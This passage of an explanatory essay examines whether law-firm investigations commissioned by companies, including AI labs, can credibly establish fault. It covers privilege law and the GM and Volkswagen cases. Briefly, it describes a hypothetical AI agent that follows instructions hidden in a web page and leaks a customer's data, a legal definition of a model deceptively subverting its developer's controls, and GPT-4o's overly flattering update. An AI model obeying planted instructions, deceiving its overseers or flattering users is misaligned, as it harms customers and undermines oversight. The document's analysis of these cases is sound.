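# Can company-commissioned investigations credibly establish what went wrong at an AI lab?

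## How a company investigates itself through outsiders

A commissioned investigation is an inquiry into a company's conduct by outsiders the company selects and engages, whether or not it pays them. They are usually lawyers, sometimes with accountants or engineers working under them. Dervan, a legal scholar, traces the first major American use of such inquiries to enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, in the 1960s. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now use them too. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) reported that a reconstituted board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the events.

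The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the company chooses its investigator, sets the questions, holds most of the evidence and usually decides what anyone else may read. American prosecutors and regulators still rely on these investigations and reward companies for carrying them out.

### From the first allegation to the final report

The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Recommended Practices for Companies and Their Counsel in Conducting Internal Investigations* (2020) describes the procedure in detail. It was written mainly for public companies by lawyers who had seen many different methods used.

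An inquiry usually starts with a whistleblower's letter, an auditor's query, a news story or a subpoena. The company may leave a small matter to its own lawyers or internal auditors. K&L Gates' *Conducting Internal Investigations*, a law firm's guide, recommends outside counsel when the suspected misconduct is significant or involves senior managers or directors. The board then hands oversight to a committee of independent directors, who should have had no part in the events under review. This is often the existing audit committee. When the allegations involve senior management or particular directors, boards typically set up a special committee, according to Practical Law's *Internal Investigations* (2022).

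The committee, not management, is supposed to choose the law firm, and directors who ignore this run a legal risk. The trade magazine InsideCounsel recounts that the SEC sued three audit committee members for allowing "senior management to investigate itself" after managers had picked the outside firm.

Committees also tend to avoid the company's regular law firm. A firm that hopes for more work from the managers has a motive not to criticise them, and if it once advised on the matter under review, its own lawyers may become witnesses. The American College of Trial Lawyers allows exceptions, since a regular firm may know the business well and be distant enough from the events to be objective, and a government agency will sometimes agree to the choice in advance. There is no settled test of independence. ACC Docket's *Rethinking Independence in Internal Investigations* (2018) notes that SEC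 rules require companies to let audit committees engage "independent" counsel but do not explain the word. A newly hired firm can also err the other way, finding wrongdoing to justify the committee's suspicions or the size of the bill.

The committee and the firm next sign an engagement letter. The letter and any attached contract form the terms of engagement, which set the scope, access, payment, confidentiality and publication rights. Scope means the questions, dates, people and systems that the investigators may examine. The College recommends starting narrowly, with specific allegations or explicitly defined issues. If the lawyers find another issue, they take it to the committee, which can widen the scope in writing or pass the matter to another firm. A narrow mandate controls costs and protects employees from open-ended searches for wrongdoing, but investigators can answer every question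 in the letter correctly without examining the most important one. The College also recommends that the letter give the committee and the company ownership of the documents, data and analysis, which go back to them at the end for possible use in the company's defence.

To preserve evidence, in-house lawyers then send the relevant employees a litigation hold, an instruction not to destroy documents, emails or data. The College prefers that the outside firm and its own technicians retrieve, store and analyse the material. They still need the company's lawyers and technical staff to tell them which systems exist and what each one records, so they are unlikely to search a database that nobody mentions.

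Interviews usually follow the document review. Each one opens with Upjohn warnings, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case, in which the investigator tells the employee that the firm represents the company (or the committee) and not the employee. The conversation is covered by attorney-client privilege, the rule that confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice need not be disclosed. But the privilege belongs to the company, which may later give the employee's words to prosecutors. An employee who refuses to take part can be fired. Employees who lie can be charged with obstructing justice if they know their statements may reach a government agency. The warnings do not protect an employee whose evidence embarrasses a manager. Former employees can generally decline to talk, since a law firm has no subpoena power.

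The firm may deliver its findings in writing or orally, often with slides. Oral delivery is cheaper and quicker, and it leaves less for an opponent to obtain in a later lawsuit. The College also discourages interim written reports, because early impressions may prove wrong and are hard for directors to forget. A divided board may still want a written report. Either way, the conclusions belong to the committee, and the College reminds directors to weigh the evidence for themselves.

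Finally, the client decides what to publish. It will probably lose the privilege if it discloses the findings outside its leadership, and Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that publicising them is generally not in a company's interest. Some companies publish part of the results, as Uber did in 2017 when it released its law firm's recommendations. James Park, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought secrecy could backfire on OpenAI because people would assume it had something to hide.

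### Why governments accept the arrangement

A commissioned investigation differs from both a self-investigation and a public investigation. In a self-investigation, the company's own staff do the work. A public investigator, such as the SEC, is a government body that investigates under its own legal authority and does not need the company's consent. Mondaq's *SEC Overhauls Enforcement Manual* (2026) describes how SEC staff can seek a formal order when they need to subpoena witnesses or documents.

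One small accounting case involved all three. In a statement that lawyers call the Seaboard Report, the SEC (2001) explained why it acted against Gisela de Leon-Meredith, the former controller of a company's subsidiary, but not against the parent company. Meredith had caused the company's books to be inaccurate and then covered it up. Within a week of learning of the apparent misconduct, the company's internal auditors completed a preliminary review. The board then authorised hiring an outside law firm to conduct a thorough inquiry. The company gave the SEC's staff the details, including interview notes and transcripts, and did not invoke privilege over any facts the inquiry uncovered.

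The SEC used the case to publish 13 sets of questions that it would ask before giving a company credit for cooperation. The SEC still uses this framework, and Jones Day's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Revised Enforcement Manual* (2026) describes new guidance that adds detail to it.

The government relies on companies to investigate themselves partly because its own resources are limited. Volkov argues in *The Art of Internal Investigations* (2017) that the government could not bring as many criminal cases as it does if it had to do all the investigating itself. The SEC made a similar point in 2001, adding that investors benefit sooner when companies find and correct illegal conduct. Arlen and Buell explain in *The Law of Corporate Investigations* that American law encourages such investigations by making companies broadly liable for crimes, then reducing the sanctions for those that detect,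 report and help prove them.

Company-commissioned investigations also have the advantage of speed, because a board can hire investigators on the day it hears of a problem. It often has to hurry. The SEC gives credit for self-reporting only to companies that come forward before its staff learn of the misconduct from another source. The Department of Justice announced its first department-wide policy on corporate crime in March 2026. Under that policy, a company that discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and repairs the damage in good time avoids prosecution, penalties and an outside monitor, unless there are aggravating circumstances, according to Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases* (2026). To use the policy's exception for whistleblower cases, a company must report within 120 days of receiving the internal complaint, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ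 Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

A company can also give its investigators access that other outsiders would struggle to get. It can instruct employees to hand over work documents, including those on home computers, and to sit for interviews. Its engineers can explain systems that no regulator has seen, and the law firm can hire independent specialists to check their explanations.

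The client also needs the truth for its own purposes. Directors who do not know what went wrong cannot repair it or judge whether to report it. The criminal-law incentives are weaker at an AI lab, where a serious failure may break no criminal law, but other duties now apply. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reporting rules in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company cannot tell whether it has had such an incident without investigating.

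### Three questions in one inquiry

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, follows instructions hidden in a web page and sends a customer's private data to a stranger. An inquiry might try to establish what happened technically, who at the company knew of the danger and what they decided, and whether anyone is legally liable. These questions need different evidence and skills.

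The technical question is what the root cause was, meaning the underlying technical or organisational condition without which the incident would probably not have happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts possible causes into system factors, such as a design that filters incoming text badly; contextual factors, such as the malicious page; and cognitive errors, such as the agent mistaking the page's text for its user's wishes. To test these explanations, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. The transcript, an important part of the logs, records one run of an agent, including its actions and, where kept, its written reasoning. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack such material because it is sensitive, so investigators have to get it from the company.

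Full access may still leave the cause uncertain. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes that had each looked beneficial were harmful in combination.

Establishing who knew and who decided is closer to a lawyer's ordinary work. The evidence lies in emails, interviews and what Sidhu and colleagues call organisational context, meaning records of design changes, safeguards, approvals and how staff could raise a warning. The Seaboard questions also cover how high up the chain of command people knew of the misconduct and whether senior people chose to ignore it.

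Liability depends on the law as well as the facts. A company may have ignored a clear warning without breaking any statute, or broken a reporting rule over an incident that did little damage. The engagement letter normally asks the firm that finds the facts to advise the committee on its legal exposure too, so the inquiry has two purposes. Chunias and Braceras write in a law-firm guide that by developing the facts promptly, counsel can best "control the factual narrative" and argue against prosecution. So when a company announces that its lawyers found nothing unlawful, the public learns little about whether the safeguards worked or whether a manager overruled an engineer.

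### What a clearing report is worth

The law firm Jenner & Block writes that retaining independent counsel "can signal to regulators and the public" that an inquiry will be thorough and objective. The signal is less informative if a company at fault could have sent it just as easily.

Some invented numbers make the point precisely. Take 200 companies facing an allegation, of which 100 are at fault and 100 are innocent, so that before any report the probability of fault is 50%. Each commissions an investigation. The investigators clear 90 of the 100 innocent companies. Suppose they are lenient, and clear 60 of the 100 companies at fault as well. There are now 150 clearing reports, and 60 of them concern companies at fault:

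P(fault | cleared) = 60 / (60 + 90) = 40%

A reader who started at 50% should move only to 40%. Now suppose that stricter investigators clear just 10 of the companies at fault:

P(fault | cleared) = 10 / (10 + 90) = 10%

Innocent companies get the same results in both cases, and the reports might be identical. The cases differ only in how often a company at fault is cleared, and readers can't learn that rate from the report.

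Criticism from a lenient investigator is much more informative. In the first case, the investigators find fault with 40 companies that deserve it and 10 that do not, so a critical report raises the probability of fault from 50% to 80%. A commissioned report therefore deserves more belief where it criticizes the client, if the investigators had no reason of their own to find wrongdoing.

Outsiders cannot observe the clearance rate, but they can look at the conditions that push it up or down. The SEC's questions cover several of them: who oversaw and performed the review, whether the outsiders had worked for the company before, what limits the company placed on scope, and whether it produced a "thorough and probing written report". They also ask whether the company urged employees to cooperate with the SEC's staff, though not whether those employees could speak safely. Five points matter most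 in judging an investigation of an AI lab:

1. Who chose the investigator. Managers, independent directors and outside bodies have different reasons to want a particular answer, and an investigator may hope for more work from whoever did the choosing.
2. Scope. A company at fault can get an honest clearance by leaving the damaging period, person or system out of the terms of engagement.
3. Access to evidence. Investigators who can search the original logs and messages are harder to mislead than investigators who receive a selection, and in an AI incident much depends on whether they see complete transcripts.
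4. Protection of witnesses. The employees who know most may also have the most to lose, particularly when the company can read their statements and decide their future.
5. Control of publication. The client may hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from the outsiders' report before publication, or it may publish only a summary of its own. If companies release the reports that clear them and withhold the rest, silence becomes a sign of fault, but a weak one, because an innocent company may also have legal reasons to publish nothing.

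## What legal privilege protects and what it keeps from the public

When a company has a legal reason to publish nothing about an investigation, it is usually privilege. American law gives companies two relevant protections.

Where attorney-client privilege applies, an opponent cannot obtain communications between lawyer and client, even if it badly needs them, unless the client was using the lawyer to further a crime or fraud. Work product, which is material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, has weaker protection. An opponent can obtain it by showing that it substantially needs the material and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, judges must shield the lawyers' own impressions and theories. For example, if a company has wiped a server since its consultant examined it, a court might order the company to disclose the consultant's measurements,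 but almost certainly not the lawyer's memo on what they mean for the case.

Neither protection covers facts. A plaintiff's lawyer can ask an engineer under oath whether she knew of a fault, but not what she told the company's lawyers about it. Emails and logs that already existed do not become privileged when someone sends them to a law firm.

### Upjohn and the employee's interview

The modern rules for corporate investigations come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win government business. The company's general counsel sent a questionnaire to its managers abroad. He and outside lawyers then interviewed those managers and 33 other officers and employees. Upjohn sent the SEC and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a report disclosing some of the payments,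 and the IRS demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes.

An appeals court had ruled that the privilege covered only employees senior enough to act on the lawyers' advice, known as the control group. It feared that a wider privilege would create a "zone of silence" over company affairs. The Supreme Court rejected this test because middle-ranking and junior employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and are often the ones who know what happened. It also thought the IRS was no worse off than if the interviews had never happened. Upjohn had supplied the names of the people interviewed, and the IRS had already questioned about 25 of them. Reading the lawyers' notes would have been more convenient, but the Court did not think that justified overriding the privilege.

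Lawyers developed the warnings that now open such interviews; they are not in the Court's opinion. The Court noted only that Upjohn's employees knew the company was questioning them to get legal advice. Lawyers added the warnings because the privilege belongs to the company. An employee cannot waive it to make what she said public, although she can still tell a regulator the underlying facts.

### Investigations with more than one purpose

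Companies rarely investigate for legal reasons alone. An AI developer wants to know its liability, but it also has to fix its model and may have to report the incident. *Upjohn* did not settle how much of an investigation's purpose has to be legal for privilege to apply.

The best-known answer came from a case about military contracts in Iraq. In 2005 Harry Barko, a former employee of the defence contractor Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), sued the company under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. He alleged inflated costs and kickbacks, and asked for the reports of KBR's own investigation. The trial judge, James Gwin, read them privately and called them "eye-openers". He said they contained evidence that a subcontractor had paid off KBR employees, who steered business to it. The cost of one water-truck rental had grown from $45,000 to $195,000. In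 March 2014 Gwin ordered KBR to disclose the reports. He reasoned that KBR had investigated because defence regulations and company policy required it, and would have done so even if it had not wanted legal advice.

The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) overruled him in June 2014. Barko's lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2014), reprinted both opinions with their petition to the Supreme Court. Brett Kavanaugh, who later became a Supreme Court justice, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an investigation, even if a regulation requires the investigation. In-house lawyers can run it, and non-lawyers can conduct the interviews at their direction. Kavanaugh acknowledged that the privilege might keep critical evidence from the court in this case.

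The petition argued that the test was so vague that almost any corporate communication could pass it, and that other appeals courts required legal advice to be the primary purpose. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Court had another chance to give guidance in 2023, in a dispute over a law firm's tax records, but dismissed that case without deciding the question, according to the news column *Appeals court halts 'shockwave' attorney-client privilege ruling*. So the test still varies from court to court.

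The *KBR* rule matters to AI developers because new laws give them reasons to investigate. Suppose a developer's lawyers investigate whether California's SB 53 requires the company to report an incident. A court that followed *KBR* would probably treat their inquiry as privileged, but not the facts that the developer then had to give the state.

### Why Capital One had to hand over its forensic report

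A company can lose the protection through the way it commissions technical work. The bank Capital One had kept the cybersecurity firm Mandiant under contract since 2015 so that Mandiant could respond quickly to an incident. In July 2019 the bank confirmed a data breach and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later, the three signed a letter under which Mandiant would provide the same services as in the existing contract, but at the law firm's direction. Mandiant's fees came first from a retainer the bank had already paid and then from the bank's cybersecurity budget, though the bank later relabelled the budget payments as legal expenses. The report went to the law firm first, but about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant eventually received it.

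Customers suing Capital One over a data breach asked for Mandiant's report on it, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to give it to them (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, 2020). Nobody disputed that lawsuits were likely when Mandiant began. The bank lost because it could not show that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of lawsuits. It had already arranged to receive the same information for business reasons before arranging to receive it through its lawyers. The judge decided only the claim to work-product protection. The plaintiffs received the report under a protective order limiting how they could use it, so the ruling did not make the report public.

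The judge noted that companies could protect such work by using different vendors, scopes or teams. Lawyers call this a dual-track investigation. One team finds and repairs the fault, knowing that its work may come out in court, while a second team helps the lawyers prepare for litigation. A Minnesota court accepted this arrangement in 2015 in a case over a data breach at the retailer Target, after reading the disputed documents privately. But a company has to show that it really ran two investigations. Capital One pointed to a report by its own cybersecurity staff, which the judge found short and somewhat conclusory. In 2021 a federal court in Washington rejected a similar argument from the law firm Clark Hill, which had little evidence that its second investigation had happened.

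If an AI lab used a dual-track investigation, plaintiffs might get the engineers' account of how the system failed, while the lawyers' account of who knew of the danger and what they decided stayed privileged.

### FirstEnergy and the later use of legal advice

In July 2020, federal prosecutors charged Larry Householder, a former speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives. They alleged that an electricity company, understood to be FirstEnergy, had put millions of dollars into his campaign funds to secure a law that promised it a $1.3 billion bailout. FirstEnergy's share price fell 45% the day after the complaint became public. Within a week, the company and a committee of its independent directors had each hired a law firm to investigate. Shareholders sued and asked for everything the law firms had produced.

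A trial judge granted the request, partly because FirstEnergy had used the findings to make business decisions. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed that decision in *In re FirstEnergy Corp* (2025). It held that privilege depends on whether a company sought legal advice, regardless of what it later did with that advice. The judges also rejected the shareholders' argument that the investigators merely reported facts. They said there is "no such thing as legal advice without facts", and that the firms had also assessed whether the conduct was lawful and what liability might follow.

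FirstEnergy and Capital One both used their investigations for business as well as legal purposes. But FirstEnergy hired its investigators in response to a criminal complaint and subpoenas, whereas Capital One had ordered its investigators' work years in advance. An AI lab's inquiry into alleged misconduct by an executive would look more like FirstEnergy's investigation, while its technical review of a model failure would look more like Capital One's, especially if the lab reviews every serious failure.

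The shareholders soon complained to the court that FirstEnergy was holding up depositions by reading the decision too broadly, according to Corso (2025) in *FirstEnergy Investors Seek Clarity On 6th Circ. Privilege Order*. The judges refused to reconsider the decision and, on November 19, 2025, refused to clarify it, as Perera (2025) reported in *6th Circ. Won't Explain Docs Ruling To FirstEnergy Investors*. A witness who learned much of what she knows from the company's lawyers may find it hard to separate facts from communications about them, even though the distinction is clear in principle.

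### England's narrower rule

English law makes it harder for companies to claim privilege over interviews. In December 2010 a whistleblower alleged corruption at a Kazakh subsidiary of the mining company ENRC, which hired lawyers and forensic accountants to investigate. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, encouraged ENRC to consider reporting its own conduct. After more than 30 meetings and discussions the process broke down, and the SFO went to court to obtain documents, including notes of 184 interviews.

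England has two kinds of privilege, as Leveson, Vos and McCombe explained in *SFO v. ENRC* (2018). Legal advice privilege covers communications between a lawyer and the client, but for a company "the client" includes only people whose task is to seek and receive the advice. It doesn't cover an interview with an ordinary employee, much like the control-group test that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Upjohn*. The three appeal judges saw much force in the arguments for changing this rule, but only the UK Supreme Court could change it. Litigation privilege can cover interviews with anyone if the company reasonably expects adversarial proceedings and the document's dominant purpose is to deal with them.

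The trial judge thought ENRC met neither condition. Leveson and his fellow appeal judges thought it met both, because the SFO had made the threat of prosecution plain and avoiding prosecution counted as a litigation purpose. ENRC had since sued Dechert, the law firm that had run most of the inquiry, and Dechert's defence stated that the risk of a British criminal case was not a material factor in its instructions on Kazakhstan. The appeal judges replied that the client's motives decided the question, and that litigation had soon become the main purpose even if it was not at the start.

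Routine safety reviews are less likely to be privileged. The judges contrasted ENRC with *Waugh*, an older case about a fatal railway accident. The British Railways Board prepared a report after every accident, and its report on this one served railway safety and litigation equally. The report was not privileged because litigation was not its dominant purpose. An AI lab that reviews every serious incident would have the same difficulty claiming privilege in England, but an American court applying the *KBR* test could protect the review if lawyers led it and legal advice was a significant purpose.

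### Why sharing a report is risky

Privilege lets a company withhold information but does not require it to. A lab that says it "cannot" publish its lawyers' findings usually means it does not want to accept the legal consequences of publishing them.

A company usually waives, or loses, privilege by sharing protected material with an outsider. It generally waives attorney-client privilege when it voluntarily discloses the substance of a communication to any third party, but it waives work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary. FirstEnergy gave thousands of documents to its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, but the Sixth Circuit did not regard the auditor as an adversary, so any work product among the documents stayed protected. A regulator investigating a company usually does count as an adversary.

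If a company gives the SEC its interview notes to earn credit for cooperation, shareholders who sue over the same events can then demand the notes too. Selective waiver would let the company show documents to the government and still withhold them from everyone else, but most federal appeals courts that have considered it have rejected it. In 2002 the Sixth Circuit refused to apply it to the hospital company Columbia/HCA, which had given the Department of Justice its billing audits under a confidentiality agreement. The judges reasoned that privilege exists so that clients will talk frankly to their lawyers, and that a client who shows the results to an opponent has given up that confidence. They also did not want companies choosing which opponents could see the evidence. The Eighth Circuit accepted selective waiver in 1978 and remains the main exception.

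Companies already cooperate with the government without selective waiver, because the penalties for refusing can be severe. This weakens its supporters' argument that the government would get more evidence if companies had less to fear from cooperating. A federal rule adopted in 2008 also limits what companies risk. A company that discloses privileged material to a federal agency generally loses protection only for what it disclosed, unless fairness requires the rest to be read alongside it. English practice is more accommodating. ENRC, for example, gave the SFO its report on Kazakhstan under a specific waiver and kept the interview notes.

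American companies have learned to disclose an investigation's conclusions but withhold the reasoning behind them. FirstEnergy revealed parts of its investigation in an agreement to avoid prosecution, but the Sixth Circuit found that it had not waived privilege, because it had disclosed mostly facts that opponents could already obtain and some bare conclusions. *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, presents the case as support for predictable privilege. After the ruling, the safest course for a company is to release the result and say little about how its lawyers reached it.

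The same fear helps explain the preference for oral briefings, but an oral briefing can also waive protection. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge in Florida ruled that a law firm had waived protection for its interview notes by reading or summarising them to SEC staff. Lawyers therefore have a reason to keep even oral briefings general. A one-page statement that investigators found no misconduct carries little legal risk, but it gives readers almost nothing to check.

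Companies can exaggerate the risk that publishing a report will waive privilege. A court let General Motors withhold its interview notes even after the company had published the report based on them. But American privilege offers little protection in some countries. German prosecutors, for example, seized Volkswagen's investigation files from the Munich office of its American law firm.

### Candour and concealment

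The usual defence of privilege is that people will not tell lawyers the truth if others may later read it. In *Upjohn*, the government argued that the threat of liability already gives companies reason enough to consult lawyers. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the depth and quality of investigations would still suffer without privilege, but cited no evidence. A survey of 108 laypeople, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1962, gives the prediction some support: 55 said they would be less likely to give a lawyer information if the privilege disappeared, 37 said they would not, and 16 did not know.

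Those people were asked about privilege in general. An employee in a corporate investigation is in a weaker position, because the company controls both the privilege and her job. If she listens to the warnings, privilege should do little to make her candid. It reassures the company more, since the company decides whether to investigate and how much to write down. Leveson and colleagues made this argument, warning that companies might not investigate at all if prosecutors could take the results. But an AI lab has to investigate a failing product to repair it, so without privilege the written record would be more likely to suffer. Lawyers might keep fewer notes, and the technical report might not state an embarrassing cause plainly.

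The objection is that a company can use an investigation's conclusion while hiding its basis. Courts partly address this by normally requiring a company that relies on privileged advice in its claim or defence to let the other side examine it. KBR's case showed the limits of that rule when it returned to the appeals court. KBR had told Gwin, the trial judge, that it reports suspected kickbacks to the government when it has reason to, that it had investigated Barko's allegations, and that it had made no report. Gwin thought this invited the inference that the investigation had found nothing, and he again ordered disclosure. Wilkins (2015), in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc*, overruled him for a new panel of judges because KBR had not said outright that the investigation cleared it or asked for any relief on that ground. The law firm Cadwalader, in *DC Circuit Upholds Attorney-Client Privilege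 Again* (2015), wrote that the decision greatly reduced opponents' ability to claim that a company waives privilege whenever it mentions an investigation in litigation.

Outside court, the public has even less protection. A company can announce that its lawyers cleared an executive without relying on that claim in a lawsuit, and journalists cannot question the lawyers under oath. Under *Upjohn*, opponents can still find the facts for themselves, but this is much harder for people without subpoena power.

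The candour argument is a good reason to keep interviews and legal advice confidential, but a poor one for withholding the facts of an incident, because a company can publish a timeline compiled from its logs and business records without revealing its lawyers' advice. If it publishes only a favourable conclusion, readers should give that conclusion little weight.

### One AI incident, four kinds of evidence

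In the earlier example, an AI agent followed hidden instructions in a web page and sent a customer's private data to a stranger. The customer now threatens to sue, and the developer hires a law firm to investigate. The customer later asks an American court for four things.

The agent's logs, including the transcript and any written reasoning in it, would almost certainly not be privileged, because the system recorded them in the ordinary course of business, before anyone called a lawyer. The court might limit who can read them, since they could contain other customers' data or trade secrets. The law firm's annotated selection of important passages would have a much better claim to protection, because it would reveal what the lawyers thought mattered.

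An engineer's interview with the law firm would probably be privileged under *Upjohn*. The customer could still question her under oath about what she knew, and could obtain the messages in which she warned colleagues about the agent before the incident. In England, the developer would have to show that it reasonably expected litigation at the time of the interview and that this was the interview's dominant purpose. The customer's threat to sue would help show the first, but might not be enough to show the second.

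It is hardest to predict whether the forensic report would be protected. If the developer's usual security contractor wrote it under an existing agreement, and engineers used it to repair the agent, a court following *Capital One* would probably order disclosure. If the law firm hired a separate team to help it assess the customer's claim, while the contractor wrote its own full report for the engineers, the law firm's version would probably be protected. The customer might still obtain some of the test results by showing substantial need, for example if the developer had since retired the model and deleted the copy that failed. The consultants' records of how it behaved might then be the only ones left, and no outside expert could repeat their tests.

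The board briefing would probably be privileged where the lawyers explained the findings and advised on liability. White & Case's *Privilege Restored* lists presentations to ENRC's board among the documents the SFO wanted. Even the trial judge who rejected most of ENRC's claims accepted that legal advice privilege covered the presentations. But a chief technology officer's slides on the repair schedule are business information, and having a lawyer in the room would not make them legal advice.

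## General Motors and Volkswagen: one report published, one withheld

General Motors (GM) and Volkswagen each hired a law firm to investigate an engineering scandal, and each later admitted wrongdoing to the U.S. Department of Justice. The public can read the 315-page report on GM, but Volkswagen never released its investigators' findings.

### How GM's engineers misread the defect

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a brush from the driver's knee could move the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the power steering and power brakes failed, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. Within weeks the recall covered 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States, according to the *Consent Order* (2014), GM's settlement with the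 National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

Anton Valukas, the lawyer who led GM's investigation, explained the delay to a Senate subcommittee (Valukas, 2014, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*). A single engineer had approved a switch that fell far below GM's specification. Other engineers knew from the start of production that the cars could stall while moving, but did not consider this a safety issue. Those who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realize the airbags failed whenever the key slipped to "accessory". GM therefore treated the fault as a matter of "customer convenience", a phrase GM Authority (2014) quoted from the report, and its committees debated whether any repair was worth the cost.

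One of those committees should have caught the mistake. Valukas (2014) wrote in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that it brought together engineers from different vehicle systems so that they would recognise when a problem in one system affected another.

In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stiffer one but kept the old part number. Investigators then spent years trying to understand why the accident data changed so much with the 2008 models when the switch appeared to be the same. The engineer told them, falsely, that he had never changed it. In 2013 an expert hired by a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart, compared them and found the change. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

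That expert did not need GM's permission to examine the faulty part, as outsiders usually would with a withdrawn AI model.

### A familiar law firm and a deadline

Valukas was a former federal prosecutor and the chairman of Jenner & Block. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and its board retained him when his firm was already GM's outside counsel. The World Socialist Web Site (2014), a partisan outlet hostile to GM, reported that Jenner & Block had worked on GM's 2009 bankruptcy and been lead outside counsel in its $23.1 billion share offering in 2010. One of the firm's lawyers, Robert Osborne, had been GM's general counsel from 2006 to 2009, while the defect went unrepaired. *How Institutional Defects Get Ignored* (2014), on the blog New Economic Perspectives, called the claim of independence "farcical", but also quoted a professor who thought Valukas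 was a good choice because he would not sacrifice his reputation for GM.

Valukas and his firm also had closer ties to GM. The ABA Journal's *GM hires Valukas of Jenner & Block for internal recall probe* reported at the start of the investigation that he would work with GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, whose department had handled the lawsuits over the crashes. Jenner & Block was also advising GM on the Justice Department's criminal investigation, so the firm had to establish what GM had done wrong while helping to defend it.

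The investigators had extensive access. In 70 days they collected over 41 million documents and held over 350 interviews with 230 witnesses, according to a later ruling by Judge Jesse Furman (Furman (2015), *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation*). They copied top executives' hard drives, and Valukas said they tested employees' statements against documents and other witnesses. But the collection averaged nearly 600,000 documents a day, so they relied on search terms to find the relevant ones.

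An article in ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, noted that the report acknowledged substantial relevant material that nobody had reviewed. The article called the report "substantial, but not necessarily authoritative", and complained that Congress and the media treated it as authoritative. GM also could not compel other companies to cooperate. At the hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015), Senator Dean Heller said that, according to the report, the switch's manufacturer, Delphi, had relevant documents it did not supply. Valukas replied that his account was complete without them.

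GM had promised openness and accepted a legal duty to hand over the report. On 1 April 2014, in her *Written Testimony of General Motors Chief Executive Officer Mary Barra* (2014), Barra told Congress that GM would be "fully transparent" once it had answers. The consent order then required GM to give NHTSA a complete copy by 30 June. GM also had to pay a $35 million penalty for reporting the defect late, plus $7,000 a day, from 4 April until it delivered the report, for not fully answering NHTSA's earlier questions. Valukas presented his report to the board on 29 May, and GM gave copies to Congress, the Justice Department and NHTSA. NHTSA published the report on its website with personal details removed.

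### Senior managers and the 2015 settlement

The report described failures throughout the company but cleared Barra and Millikin and found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice president and a senior product-liability lawyer.

Several senators questioned why Millikin had kept his job. Claire McCaskill, who chaired the hearing, listed four occasions between October 2010 and April 2013 when outside lawyers had warned his department that GM might face punitive damages, which courts impose for outrageous conduct. Millikin said he had learned of the connection between the switch and the airbags only in February 2014. Barra defended him as a man of "incredibly high integrity" and said his senior lawyers had failed to bring him the information.

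In September 2015 GM entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but hold off pursuing them while the company meets certain terms. GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor. The Justice Department announced that GM had admitted failing to disclose a safety defect to NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, and misleading American consumers about it. According to the government summary *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, the charges were wire fraud and a scheme to conceal a deadly defect from the regulator, and the admitted failure to disclose lasted from spring 2012 to about February 2014. Courthouse News reported that GM officials knew by spring 2012 that the defect had caused fatal accidents.

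Much of this fits the Valukas report, which said that by 2011 GM staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures and knew that the switch might be to blame. The two accounts differ more over intent, with Valukas describing a lack of urgency and prosecutors charging a scheme to conceal. Valukas did not claim to have settled that question, and had told the Senate that government officials would have to judge the credibility of witnesses and any criminal culpability. But "no evidence of a deliberate cover-up" was the conclusion most useful to GM, and it looks the weakest beside the settlement.

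The settlement neither confirms nor refutes the report's finding that Barra and Millikin learned of the defect only when they said they did. American law can hold a company responsible for what lower-ranking employees know and do, so GM could admit concealment without implicating its leaders.

### Thirteen deaths or 124

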